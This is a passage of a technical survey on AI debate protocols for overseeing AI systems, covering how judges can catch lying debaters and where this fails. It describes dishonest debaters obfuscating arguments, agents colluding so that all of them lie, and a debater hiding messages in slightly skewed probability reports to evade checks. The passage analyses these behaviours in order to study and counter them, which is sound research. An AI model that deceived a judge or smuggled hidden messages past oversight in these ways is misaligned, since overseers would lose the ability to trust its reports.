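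A judge could stop Alice by refusing to trust a long argument whenever the opponent insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could then defeat any long, correct argument by making the same claim. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes explained that the hard part was always distinguishing honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. She also thought it plausible that her recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know.

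### Writing out every step

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is for Alice to write out the whole calculation behind her answer, including every point where it relies on human judgement. Bob looks for a mistake and names the step, and the judge checks only that step.

The name "doubly efficient" refers to the effort of both the honest debater and the judge. If the calculation has T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T (more exactly, to T log T). The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest opponent, because any false step is written down and Bob can find it by reading all T steps.

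With limited computing power, Alice can't make her argument about the 600-digit number, because she would have to write out about 10^300 divisions. But an honest debater can write out the few thousand multiplications in Fermat's test.

Cross-examination, the questioning of separate copies of the debaters, reduces the judge's work. In a simpler version without it, the debaters repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation until one step is left, as in the debate about counting primes. The judge then has to read roughly log T descriptions of the calculation's whole state, each possibly long. Cross-examination lets the judge look up single entries in Alice's transcript instead, so the amount of reading no longer depends on how much memory the calculation uses.

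People also disagree in their judgements, so in another version of the protocol Alice states how likely a person is to give each answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. The debater who is right about the overall question has at least a 3/5 chance of winning, and repeating the debate can increase that chance.

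Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long calculation, so the theorem assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the final answer is to them. If the probability of each human judgement changed by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would change by less than K percentage points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and does not depend on T, but it is still large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements when K = 1. Those constants come from a proof and could presumably be much lower.

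The larger drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation* explains that in a debate about a piece of software, the software's author would have to document every part fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was originally attractive because debaters could explore a few branches of an argument far too large to write down, and this protocol loses that advantage.

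### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation*, first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, again allows large unwritten arguments, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely the various combinations of answers to them are. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge decides a single sub-claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one. Earlier rounds have similar rewards, which depend on whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous ones.

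Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims that must all be true for it to hold, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives every sub-claim a 99 per cent probability of being true, even though Bob rejects the main claim. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says the estimate is too high. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about which sub-claim is false.

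But a dishonest Bob can give the same reply when all 100 sub-claims are true. An honest Alice can then object that an estimate is too low, but she gains only 0.01 by doing so, even though Bob is completely wrong about the main claim.

The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For a conjunction of 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, because Bob can be certain that the conclusion is false while giving each sub-claim only a 1 per cent chance of being false. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

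Because Bob can spread an error thinly across sub-claims, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. If his estimate for the main claim is wrong by e, then either his estimates contradict one another or his estimate for at least one sub-claim is wrong by at least e/ρ. Alice can collect a reward for a contradiction immediately, or follow the error down to the last round, where the judge exposes it. Either way, Bob loses more than he gained from the original lie.

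If an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable at every level, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times the debaters can split a claim. If Alice is sometimes wrong, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by being right as often as she can.

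Bob is protected only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. And if the only arguments Alice can find for a true claim are unstable, she can lose even though she is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation* presents this as erring on the side of safety.

It is also unclear how Bob would find his strategy. The theorem describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, so Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays. The proof constructs these estimates by starting from arbitrary ones and correcting them wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could do this on a hard question. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not how to train one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language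 models on a version of the protocol, but the models did not learn to play honestly.

The limit on Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, q. It contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is already about a billion when q = 10. For 100 sub-claims, the general result is useless, even though Bob's strategy in the example above was simple.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the same discussion, Irving said that a stronger Alice could steer through arguments in ways that Bob couldn't defend against.

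Barnes admired the technical work but did not think the protocol solved her original examples, because stability excludes arguments in which every step has to be right. Still, she thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that independent evidence can make an argument stable, but the judge then needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent. They leave open how often debaters can find such evidence in practice.

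### Sampling the sub-claims that matter

A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, introduced a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds on every single question. Bob neither finds the flaw nor estimates any probabilities of truth. He chooses sub-claims at random, giving more chance to those on which Alice's conclusion depends most. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q sub-claims and says whether each is true. Both sides have agreed on a rule, such as a majority vote, for combining the sub-claims. If this rule doesn't lead from her answers on the sub-claims to her answer on the question, she loses.
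2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-claims. If the result is above an agreed limit, ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to split and defend that one in the same way.
4. After d rounds, the judge decides the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

The calculation in the second step uses *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from complexity theory. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if changing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of these weights. Bob draws each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

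Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. To reverse the majority, at least 17 of those 66 would have to fail. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so that any 17 of them weigh 1 in total. All 66 together weigh 66/17, or about 3.9. With a very large number of papers, the total approaches 4, because the sixth of all papers that would have to fail is a quarter of the two-thirds that Alice counts as support.

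If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse her conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. The extreme case is a conjunction of n claims, which is false if any one of them is false. Each claim therefore needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is n.

Sensitivity depends on what Alice says about the sub-claims as well as on the rule for combining them. If she denies a conjunction because one particular part is false, her conclusion depends only on that part, and the sensitivity is 1. For example, the claim that 8,051 has no factor up to 89 is very sensitive, but denying it because 8,051 is divisible by 83 has a sensitivity of only 1.

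The table shows what this means for a debate with three rounds of splitting, if Alice uses the same kind of argument each round and the agreed limit allows it.

| Alice's argument | Sensitivity ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two-thirds said to be true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 said to be true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
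| All of 99 claims true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |
| One named claim false, so not all true | 1 | Certain | 1 |

### Why a lie is caught with probability at least ρ^(-d)

The proof follows a false answer through the rounds. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she has passed both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly.

B cannot be empty. If all her answers were right, the agreed rule would lead to the right conclusion, and hers is wrong.

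B is also sensitive, because changing her answers on exactly the sub-claims in B would make all her answers right. The rule would then give the right conclusion, which is the opposite of hers.

Bob chose his weights so that every sensitive set has total weight at least 1, including B, even though he doesn't know which sub-claims are in B. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, since otherwise Alice would have failed the sensitivity check. Bob therefore draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, the next round starts with another claim that Alice has answered wrongly, and the same reasoning applies.

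After d rounds, the probability that Alice has already lost or is defending a false answer in front of the judge is at least ρ^(-d), because each round contributes a factor of 1/ρ. If she is defending a false answer, a judge who answers the final question correctly decides against her.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. The chance that a lie survives 191 independent runs is at most (63/64)^191, which is just under 5 per cent. The judge has to decide at most 191 sub-claims over those runs, whereas checking every branch of a claim that splits three times into 99 parts would mean deciding 99³, or 970,299. An honest Alice has to answer 297 sub-claims per run, 99 in each of three rounds.

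The advantage over exhaustive checking disappears for conjunctions. When all 99 parts have to be true, random sampling needs about three times as many decisions as checking everything once. Splitting a long conjunction into pairs doesn't help much. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but covering 99 claims takes seven rounds of splitting, and 2^7 is 128. For the 600-digit number, it would take about 1,000 rounds to get down to single candidates, and Bob would have one chance in 2^1000 of reaching a factor. The protocol is useful only when both the sensitivity and the number of rounds are small.

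### How much honesty gains in a single run

An honest Alice who has a suitable argument wins every run, whatever Bob does, so *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy. Bob can follow the same instructions here against any opponent and on any question, whereas in prover-estimator debate he has to adapt to Alice, and his guarantee holds only on average over questions.

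The term slightly overstates the strength of Bob's strategy, because if he knows which sub-claim is false, he would do better to choose it than to draw at random. The theorem gives him a minimum chance of winning that he can secure without knowing where the flaw is.

That minimum can be very low. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice wins with certainty, but a liar may still win 63 runs out of 64. Honesty then raises her chance of winning by as little as 1.6 percentage points. If the debaters split claims six times instead of three, the difference can fall to one run in 4,096, and it then takes about 12,300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie.

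Repeating the debate solves this for someone checking one important answer. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer, and the chance that a liar gets through 191 runs without losing is below 5 per cent. But a system rewarded after one run gets nearly the same reward for lying as for telling the truth. Prover-estimator debate has this problem too. With the same ρ and d, it guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/256, though the last round alone can be worth up to 1.

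The guarantee for an honest Alice also holds only if she can split the claim in a way that people can recognise as legitimate, answer every sub-claim she introduces, and keep the sensitivity within the limit in every round. She loses if she knows that something is true but can support it only with a delicate chain of reasoning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers this reasonable when the sub-claims rest on rough human judgement, since a long chain of uncertain steps deserves suspicion. It is less reasonable for mathematics, where most proofs are conjunctions. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests having a program such as Lean check the mathematical steps and using debate for the rest.

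### Why no protocol can do much better without more information

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can catch liars much more often than once in 64 runs, as long as the only way to learn what a human judge would say about a question is to ask.

The argument is easiest to see with a conjunction of 99 claims. In one world all 99 are true, and in another one of them, chosen at random, is false. Bob and the judge can ask about m of the claims, so they have at most an m/99 chance of asking about the false one. Unless they do, the two worlds look identical to them. If they ask about only ten claims, they will usually be unable to tell the worlds apart, however they choose which ones to ask about.

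The same reasoning works for less sensitive arguments. A majority vote changes only if many sub-claims change together, so a random question is more likely to reveal a difference. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any way of choosing m questions, there is a set of final answers that would reverse the main conclusion if they changed, and the probability that the questions touch any of them is at most m/ρ^d.

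To be right in both worlds with a probability of at least 1 − ε, Bob and the judge must accept the claim with a probability of at least 1 − ε in one and at most ε in the other. These probabilities differ by 1 − 2ε, and they can differ only if one of the questions reveals a changed answer. So

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 5 per cent, they need at least 58 questions. The protocol uses 191 runs, about three times as many, so a better design could reduce the number somewhat but could not change how it grows with ρ and d.

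The bound assumes that the final questions are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. It counts the questions Bob settles himself as well as those he puts to the judge. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the bound, because although the judge looks at only one disputed step, Bob first has to go through all the others and predict what a person would say about each.

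The premise that human judgement can only be queried is more open to doubt. Like all earlier theoretical work on debate, it treats the judge as a black box, so the answer to one question gives no information about the next. Real judgements are related, and debaters may know how they are related. A mathematician can often see that a proposed lemma must be false without checking each case. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could detect when debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. Such a protocol could accept some long, sensitive arguments that current protocols reject.

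Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and ask whether a judge could verify the work of a single system instead. They cite a proof that no such method works for every calculation that relies on a black box, because one wrong answer among the many it gives may change the result. But if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the judge can check a random sample of them. The number of checks grows roughly as 1/ε and does not depend on the length of the calculation.

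This kind of robustness is closely related to low sensitivity, so it does not avoid the lower bound. Chen and colleagues' other case does relax the black-box premise. If the answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, they constrain one another so tightly that the judge needs only one query, at least against a cheat with limited computing power. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doubts that anyone could, because it would mean something like reading the code behind a person's opinions.

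### How much the judge has to read

How much work it takes to find a flaw is separate from how much the judge has to read once someone has found it. As the previous section described, a judge can settle a dispute about a million-step calculation by reading about 23 bits, if Bob can point to the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this in February 2026 and also showed that the judge cannot settle it by reading much less.

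Each bit the judge reads is 0 or 1 and can determine where the judge looks next. With ℓ bits, the judge can follow at most 2^ℓ different paths, which together reach fewer than 2^ℓ places in the question and the debate. If every one of the question's n bits can affect the right answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For example, the judge must read at least 20 bits to decide whether a string of a million bits contains an even number of ones. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three of these bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

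The upper and lower limits are so close that narrowing the gap would be a major result. Suppose someone found a problem with quickly checkable solutions for which the judge needs log₂ n + 6 bits. The upper limit would then imply that any circuit solving the problem needs at least 8n logic gates. When the paper appeared, the best proven minimum for such problems was about 5n gates.

These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge can read so little because Bob does the searching and reports only an address. In the dispute about the 600-digit number, Bob could name a factor with an address of about 1,000 bits, and the judge could check it with one division, but Bob has no feasible way to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such short inspections are still enough when the debaters' computing power is limited. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*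 (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also points out that a correct verdict does not determine what else the judge takes from the transcript.

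## How evidence, time and the judge limit the result

So far, debaters have mostly ruled out positions by showing that certain beliefs are inconsistent. They can also rule one out by producing a fact, such as a traffic count or a page of accounts. If both debaters know every relevant fact and can prove any of them, no false argument can rule out the truth, and nobody has to search for a hidden flaw. The judge may still reach the wrong answer, because a debate has room for only some of the facts and the debaters choose which ones.

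### Debates about facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model such exchanges as *feature debates*. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Both debaters see the whole list. Each states an answer, and over N rounds they take turns revealing one feature at a time. Debaters have no reason to lie about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge discards every world that doesn't match the revealed features and averages the answer over the rest, giving more weight to worlds that seemed more likely at the start. The debater whose answer is closer to this average wins.

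Revealing a yes-or-no feature works like an argument with no premises, except that it can never rule out the true world. The only uncertainty is therefore whether the debaters rule out enough false worlds for the judge to adopt the truth.

N rounds are enough to prove the true answer if it depends on at most N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them in their own N turns, whatever the other does, and the judge will know the answer exactly. Because a debater who gives the true answer can always prove it, anyone who gives a different answer should expect to lose.

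This can fail when there is one more relevant feature than there are rounds. Suppose the question is whether all four bridges on the town's bypass are defective, and they are. In a three-round debate, the honest debater can prove this for only three of them. The opponent has no sound bridge to show, so they spend their turns on irrelevant details such as the railings. If the judge started out thinking that each bridge had a 10 per cent chance of being defective, independently of the others, they end up giving the true answer a probability of 10 per cent. That is an error of 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. In Kovařík and Carey's proof, the judge gives the last feature a probability of zero, so the error is 1. One more round would have removed the error.

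On some questions, debate gives a poor answer whatever the truth is. Suppose a lamp has four switches, and flipping any one of them turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If every switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen only three of them still thinks the lamp is as likely to be on as off. The judge's final belief determines the winner, so both debaters do best to give one half as the probability that the lamp is on, and the error is 0.5 whether it is on or off.

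Now suppose there are many switches, all of them up, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be down. Each time a debater reveals another switch, the judge goes from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating this dependence on speaking order as a warning sign. If reversing the order changes the judge's final estimate by δ, at least one of the two estimates is wrong by δ/2 or more. But a result can be wrong even if the order makes no difference, as in the bridge debate, where the judge ends up at 10 per cent whoever speaks first.

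A dishonest debater can also use up the time. They might reveal that the traffic counter broke down in March, and the honest debater then has to spend a turn revealing that the council had a spare one running. If each problem takes two turns to answer, a dishonest debater who raises a new one every round leaves half of them unanswered until there are no more to raise.

### When partial evidence is enough

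Debates can do better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence. Every fact then multiplies the judge's odds by some number, each debater reveals their strongest facts, and the order of speakers doesn't matter.

Time still limits the result, because a short debate favours the side with the strongest single fact, even if most of the evidence is on the other side. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Ten facts each double the odds in favour of the truth, and one fact multiplies the odds against it by eight. Together they favour the truth by 128 to 1. But if each side presents one fact per round, the odds are 4 to 1 against the truth after one round, equal after three, and 2 to 1 in favour after four.

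If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can sometimes stop early. In this example, the opponent has nothing relevant to say after the first round. The judge can name the winner once the truth is ahead in the fourth round, although the remaining six rounds would make the judge more confident.

Partial evidence is also enough if later details matter less and less. In another version of the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. The answer can vary by at most L in total, and the first feature accounts for at most half of that, the next for at most a quarter, and so on. After n(n + 1)/2 rounds, one debater acting alone can bring the judge within L(n + 2)/2^(n+1) of the truth. This is about 19 per cent of L after 10 rounds and 0.6 per cent after 55. (Kovařík and Carey state a simpler bound, but a slip at the end of the proof makes it too optimistic for short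 debates.)

### The digit experiment

Feature debates generalise an early experiment with images. In 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six lit pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time. They then made it the judge of a debate between two programs that could see the whole image. Each program named a digit, and they took turns revealing three lit pixels each. One program always defended the correct digit. The other could try all nine wrong digits in separate games, and it won the image if any of them succeeded. The honest program still won on 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2 per cent of the time from random pixels, and the honest program won on 85.2 per cent of images.

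The researchers' explanation is that an image usually contains more pixels that support its true digit than any particular lie. For example, a liar who claims that a 5 is a 6 has to support the claim with pixels from an image of a 5.

The figures of 59.4 and 88.9 per cent are not quite comparable, because the classifier chose among ten digits when working alone but between two in the debate. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any wrong guess, so the judge again chose among ten. The honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time in that version with six pixels. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit.

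Commitment also reduced the advantage of speaking last. Without it, the honest program won 81.5 per cent of the time when it had the last turn and 67.4 per cent when the liar did. With it, the figures were 90.4 and 87.4 per cent.

Debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater could not refute an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. Irving and colleagues suspect this is why most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

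The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The results therefore indicate what strong play can achieve with this judge, not whether a trained system would learn to play that way.

### Agreement without accuracy

People who want the truth may stop sharing evidence once they agree. In the simulations, they could agree on something false, and this can happen even to ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions.

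Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people with the same priors can reach agreement just by telling each other their probabilities and revising them in turn. If there are finitely many things that each might have observed, they will agree after finitely many steps.

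Suppose each of them sees one fair coin, and they want to know whether the two coins match. Whatever each person sees, the other coin matches it with probability one half, so both say "one half" and agree at once. Neither learns anything from the other, because each would have said the same whichever side their coin showed. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer.

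Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the probabilities removes the problem. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a person who sees heads says "51 per cent" and a person who sees tails says "49 per cent", so the listener can tell how the speaker's coin landed. But this works only for people who state their probabilities exactly and draw every possible inference from them. Anyone who rounds to the nearest 10 per cent will say "50 per cent" in either case.

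The coins cause a problem because each is useless without the other. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, measure the value of information by how much it reduces the squared error of a person's estimate. Someone who has seen neither coin estimates one half and has a squared error of 1/4. Seeing one coin leaves this unchanged, and seeing the other as well reduces it to zero. They prove that people who nearly agree are also nearly right if, at every stage of the conversation, each person's information is worth no more to someone who already has the other's than to someone who doesn't. The coins don't meet this condition. "Nearly right" here means close to what the two would believe if they pooled everything they knew, which could still be false.

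Without such a condition, people can agree after little communication, and their agreement can be uninformative. Frongillo and colleagues describe Scott Aaronson's earlier result that the amount of communication two people need to approximately agree does not depend on how much they know. Two experts with decades of learning could agree after a short exchange that leaves most of what they know unused.

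Two people who hold the same probability may also revise it after they talk. In an example from a LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time, and two people are trying to work out which side that is. Someone flips it twice, and each person sees one of the flips without knowing which one the other saw. If both see heads, each thinks the coin has a 90 per cent chance of favouring heads. When one of them says so, the other's estimate rises to 94 per cent, because they may have seen different flips.

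It is also hard to tell from outside whether an exchange has finished. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. A judge's settled opinion is therefore not a reliable sign that a debate has finished. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that, however much the opinions swing, an outsider with a finite transcript can never rule out that they came from two rational people.

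All these results assume that people start from the same probabilities. *Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, cites polls from before and after Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to a US Senate committee in 2018. The share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42 to 22 per cent, but afterwards 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Rational people who hear the same evidence can move apart if they differ on background questions such as which sources to trust, though polls can't establish that these people reasoned well.

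### When rivals reveal everything

AI debaters have a reason to share what they know only if it helps them win. Economists have studied when self-interested parties will reveal everything anyway, assuming these parties can hide facts but not invent them.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) is the classic analysis. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise it in *Competition in Persuasion*, the parties reveal everything in the only equilibrium if, whatever the facts are, at least one of them wants the judge to know them. If the judge were left with a mistaken view, that party could prove the facts and would gain by doing so, so this could not be an equilibrium. Two parties with directly opposed interests meet the condition, because any mistake that helps one of them hurts the other.

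A sceptical judge may be able to learn the facts without competition between the parties. Suppose a shopkeeper who wants compensation could prove how much trade they lost but says nothing. The judge can assume that the loss was as small as possible, which gives any shopkeeper who lost more a reason to show the accounts. This works only if the judge knows what the shopkeeper wants and what evidence they could have produced. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally bring out all the information when judges lack such knowledge or sophistication, although it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

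The argument also depends on disclosure being free. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that if parties can prove anything true at no cost, adding a competitor never leaves the judge worse off. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that when disclosure is costly, adding even an opposed competitor can leave the judge worse off. In their model, each party has separate evidence or none at all. A party who is undecided about disclosing knows that silence would make the judge think worse of their case than it deserves. If they expect the other party's evidence to bring the judge closer to the truth anyway, they have less reason to pay for disclosure. Each party therefore discloses less when the other discloses more, and the judge can learn less from two parties than from one. If hiding evidence is costly instead, for example because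 of fines, each party discloses more when the other does.

The outcome also depends on what each party can reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies whose drugs each work well for a fifth of patients. Half of all patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the rest buy one only if it will probably work for them. If both companies reveal which patients their drug works for, each sells to 34 per cent of patients, compared with 25 per cent if neither does. But a company that reveals this alone sells to only 20 per cent while its competitor sells to 40 per cent, because patients who learn that one drug won't work for them try the other. So neither company reveals anything. If each could test the other's drug, it would gain by publishing the results, and patients could learn everything. AI debate has this advantage, since each debater can attack the other's answer.

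Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out a competitor's evidence with useless messages. A fixed number of turns in a debate limits both useless and useful messages.

### A judge who ignores how evidence was chosen

A sceptical judge would have got the bridge debate right. If any of the four bridges had been sound, the opponent could have shown it in a single turn and won. The opponent talked about the railings instead, so a sceptical judge would have inferred that no bridge was sound. Kovařík and Carey's judge cannot draw this inference, because their model makes the judge treat the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, a mistake called *selection neglect*.

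Giving both sides equal time does not correct for selective evidence. Suppose a fifth of a town's shops lost 9 per cent of their trade and the rest lost 4 per cent, so the average loss was 5 per cent. One debater wants the judge to overestimate the loss, and the other wants the judge to underestimate it. If each fills half the time with true figures from the shops that best support their side, the judge hears about equally many shops of each kind and concludes that the average loss was 6.5 per cent.

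*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), the source of these numbers, proposes a different rule. Each debater gets, for example, 50 randomly chosen shops before anyone sees the figures, and may withhold a shop's figure but not replace it with another. One debater will show the 10 or so shops in their set that lost 9 per cent, and the other will show the 40 or so in theirs that lost 4 per cent. The judge averages these 50 figures and gets 5 per cent, the right answer. Cao and Sun prove that this works when there are many cases and both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. But feature debates, like most formal debates, are closer to the rule that fails, because a debater can use every turn to present the strongest remaining fact.

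More skilful debaters do not correct for a judge's bias. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (Tyre, 2022) compares debate to a market whose customers overestimate how much they will enjoy lollipops. Competition brings the price down to the cost of production, but people still buy too many. Competition between debaters similarly selects the arguments that persuade the judge most, so if the judge has a bias, the best debaters will be the best at exploiting it.

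### Why two agents tell the truth and three lie

The number of debaters can also change the result when the judge just adds up the evidence. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses AI agents that choose between two answers, A and B, and know that A is correct. They answer in turn, and each hears the earlier answers. If they all agree, the judge has to accept their answer. If not, each agent presents one piece of evidence for its own answer in every round. Each piece for B adds 1 to B's score, and each piece for A adds slightly more than 1 to A's, because the truth is slightly easier to support. The debate is long enough to outweigh the judge's initial opinion, and the answer with the higher score wins. So A wins if the agents are evenly split, and otherwise the majority's answer wins.

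The judge selects at random one of the agents that named the winning answer, and that agent receives a reward of 1. The agents also slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, so in this example each loses 0.05 if the judge accepts A, the correct answer.

With two agents, the second always names A. If the first has named A, naming B would lose the debate. If the first has named B, naming A wins the whole reward, which is 0.95 after the small loss, while agreeing on B gives only 0.5. The first agent can predict this, so it names A too, and each gets 0.45. Both would prefer to lie together and get 0.5 each, but the second agent would always break such an agreement.

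With three agents, we can work backwards from the last one. The table gives the payoff of the agent whose turn it is, assuming that later agents choose what is best for themselves.

| Answers so far | Payoff for naming A | Payoff for naming B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.28 | −0.05 | A |
| One A and one B | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| B and B | 0 | 0.33 | B |
| A | 0.28 | 0.50 | B |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | B |
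| None | 0 | 0.33 | B |

The small preference for a wrong verdict matters when the first two agents disagree and the third has to break the tie. Either answer would then win and give the third agent half the reward, so it chooses B. It therefore names B unless both earlier answers were A, which means the second agent can name B and count on the third to join it. The first agent would be outvoted if it told the truth, so it names B as well. All three lie, no debate takes place, and the correct answer is not among the judge's options.

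Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for larger groups if the truth is only slightly easier to support and the agents only slightly prefer a wrong verdict. An even number of agents all tell the truth, and an odd number all lie. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the judge to be right. Two well-meaning agents then both lie, because the false answer would win an even split.

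These results depend heavily on the rules. If three agents had to name their answers at the same time, lying together would still be an equilibrium, but so would telling the truth together, since an agent that lied alone would lose. The judge also counts evidence from two agents twice, even if they make the same case. The model is therefore a poor guide to how many debaters to use, but it shows that adding one can switch a group from telling the truth to lying.

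### What else the judge learns

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some freedom to influence what else the judge believes. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater might also want the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to neglect. All their claims can be true and the verdict correct, even though nobody has debated who was to blame.

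To measure this effect, Holland and colleagues use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater reports probabilities and the other can challenge them. Suppose the reporting debater encodes a message by moving every figure slightly up or down. Each change is too small to challenge, but over many rounds the changes form a pattern that reveals the message to anyone who knows how to read it. Larger changes would reveal it sooner, but they would also make the debater more likely to lose to a challenge. Holland and colleagues prove that, within a certain range, the debater can reveal a lot and still win about as often as before.

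The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a series of recent reports as well as single reports. Because honest errors tend to cancel out, the average can reveal a steady lean in one direction. A longer series exposes a smaller lean but gives the judge more reports to check. The remedy makes it harder to hide a message in slightly inaccurate figures, but it would not stop the debater in the bridge example, who reports nothing inaccurate and only chooses which true evidence to present.

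## Whether training leads debaters to honest play

A proof that honest play is an equilibrium shows that debaters who already play honestly have no reason to stop. But training starts with models that may argue badly or dishonestly and changes them gradually in response to verdicts, so it may never reach the honest equilibrium.

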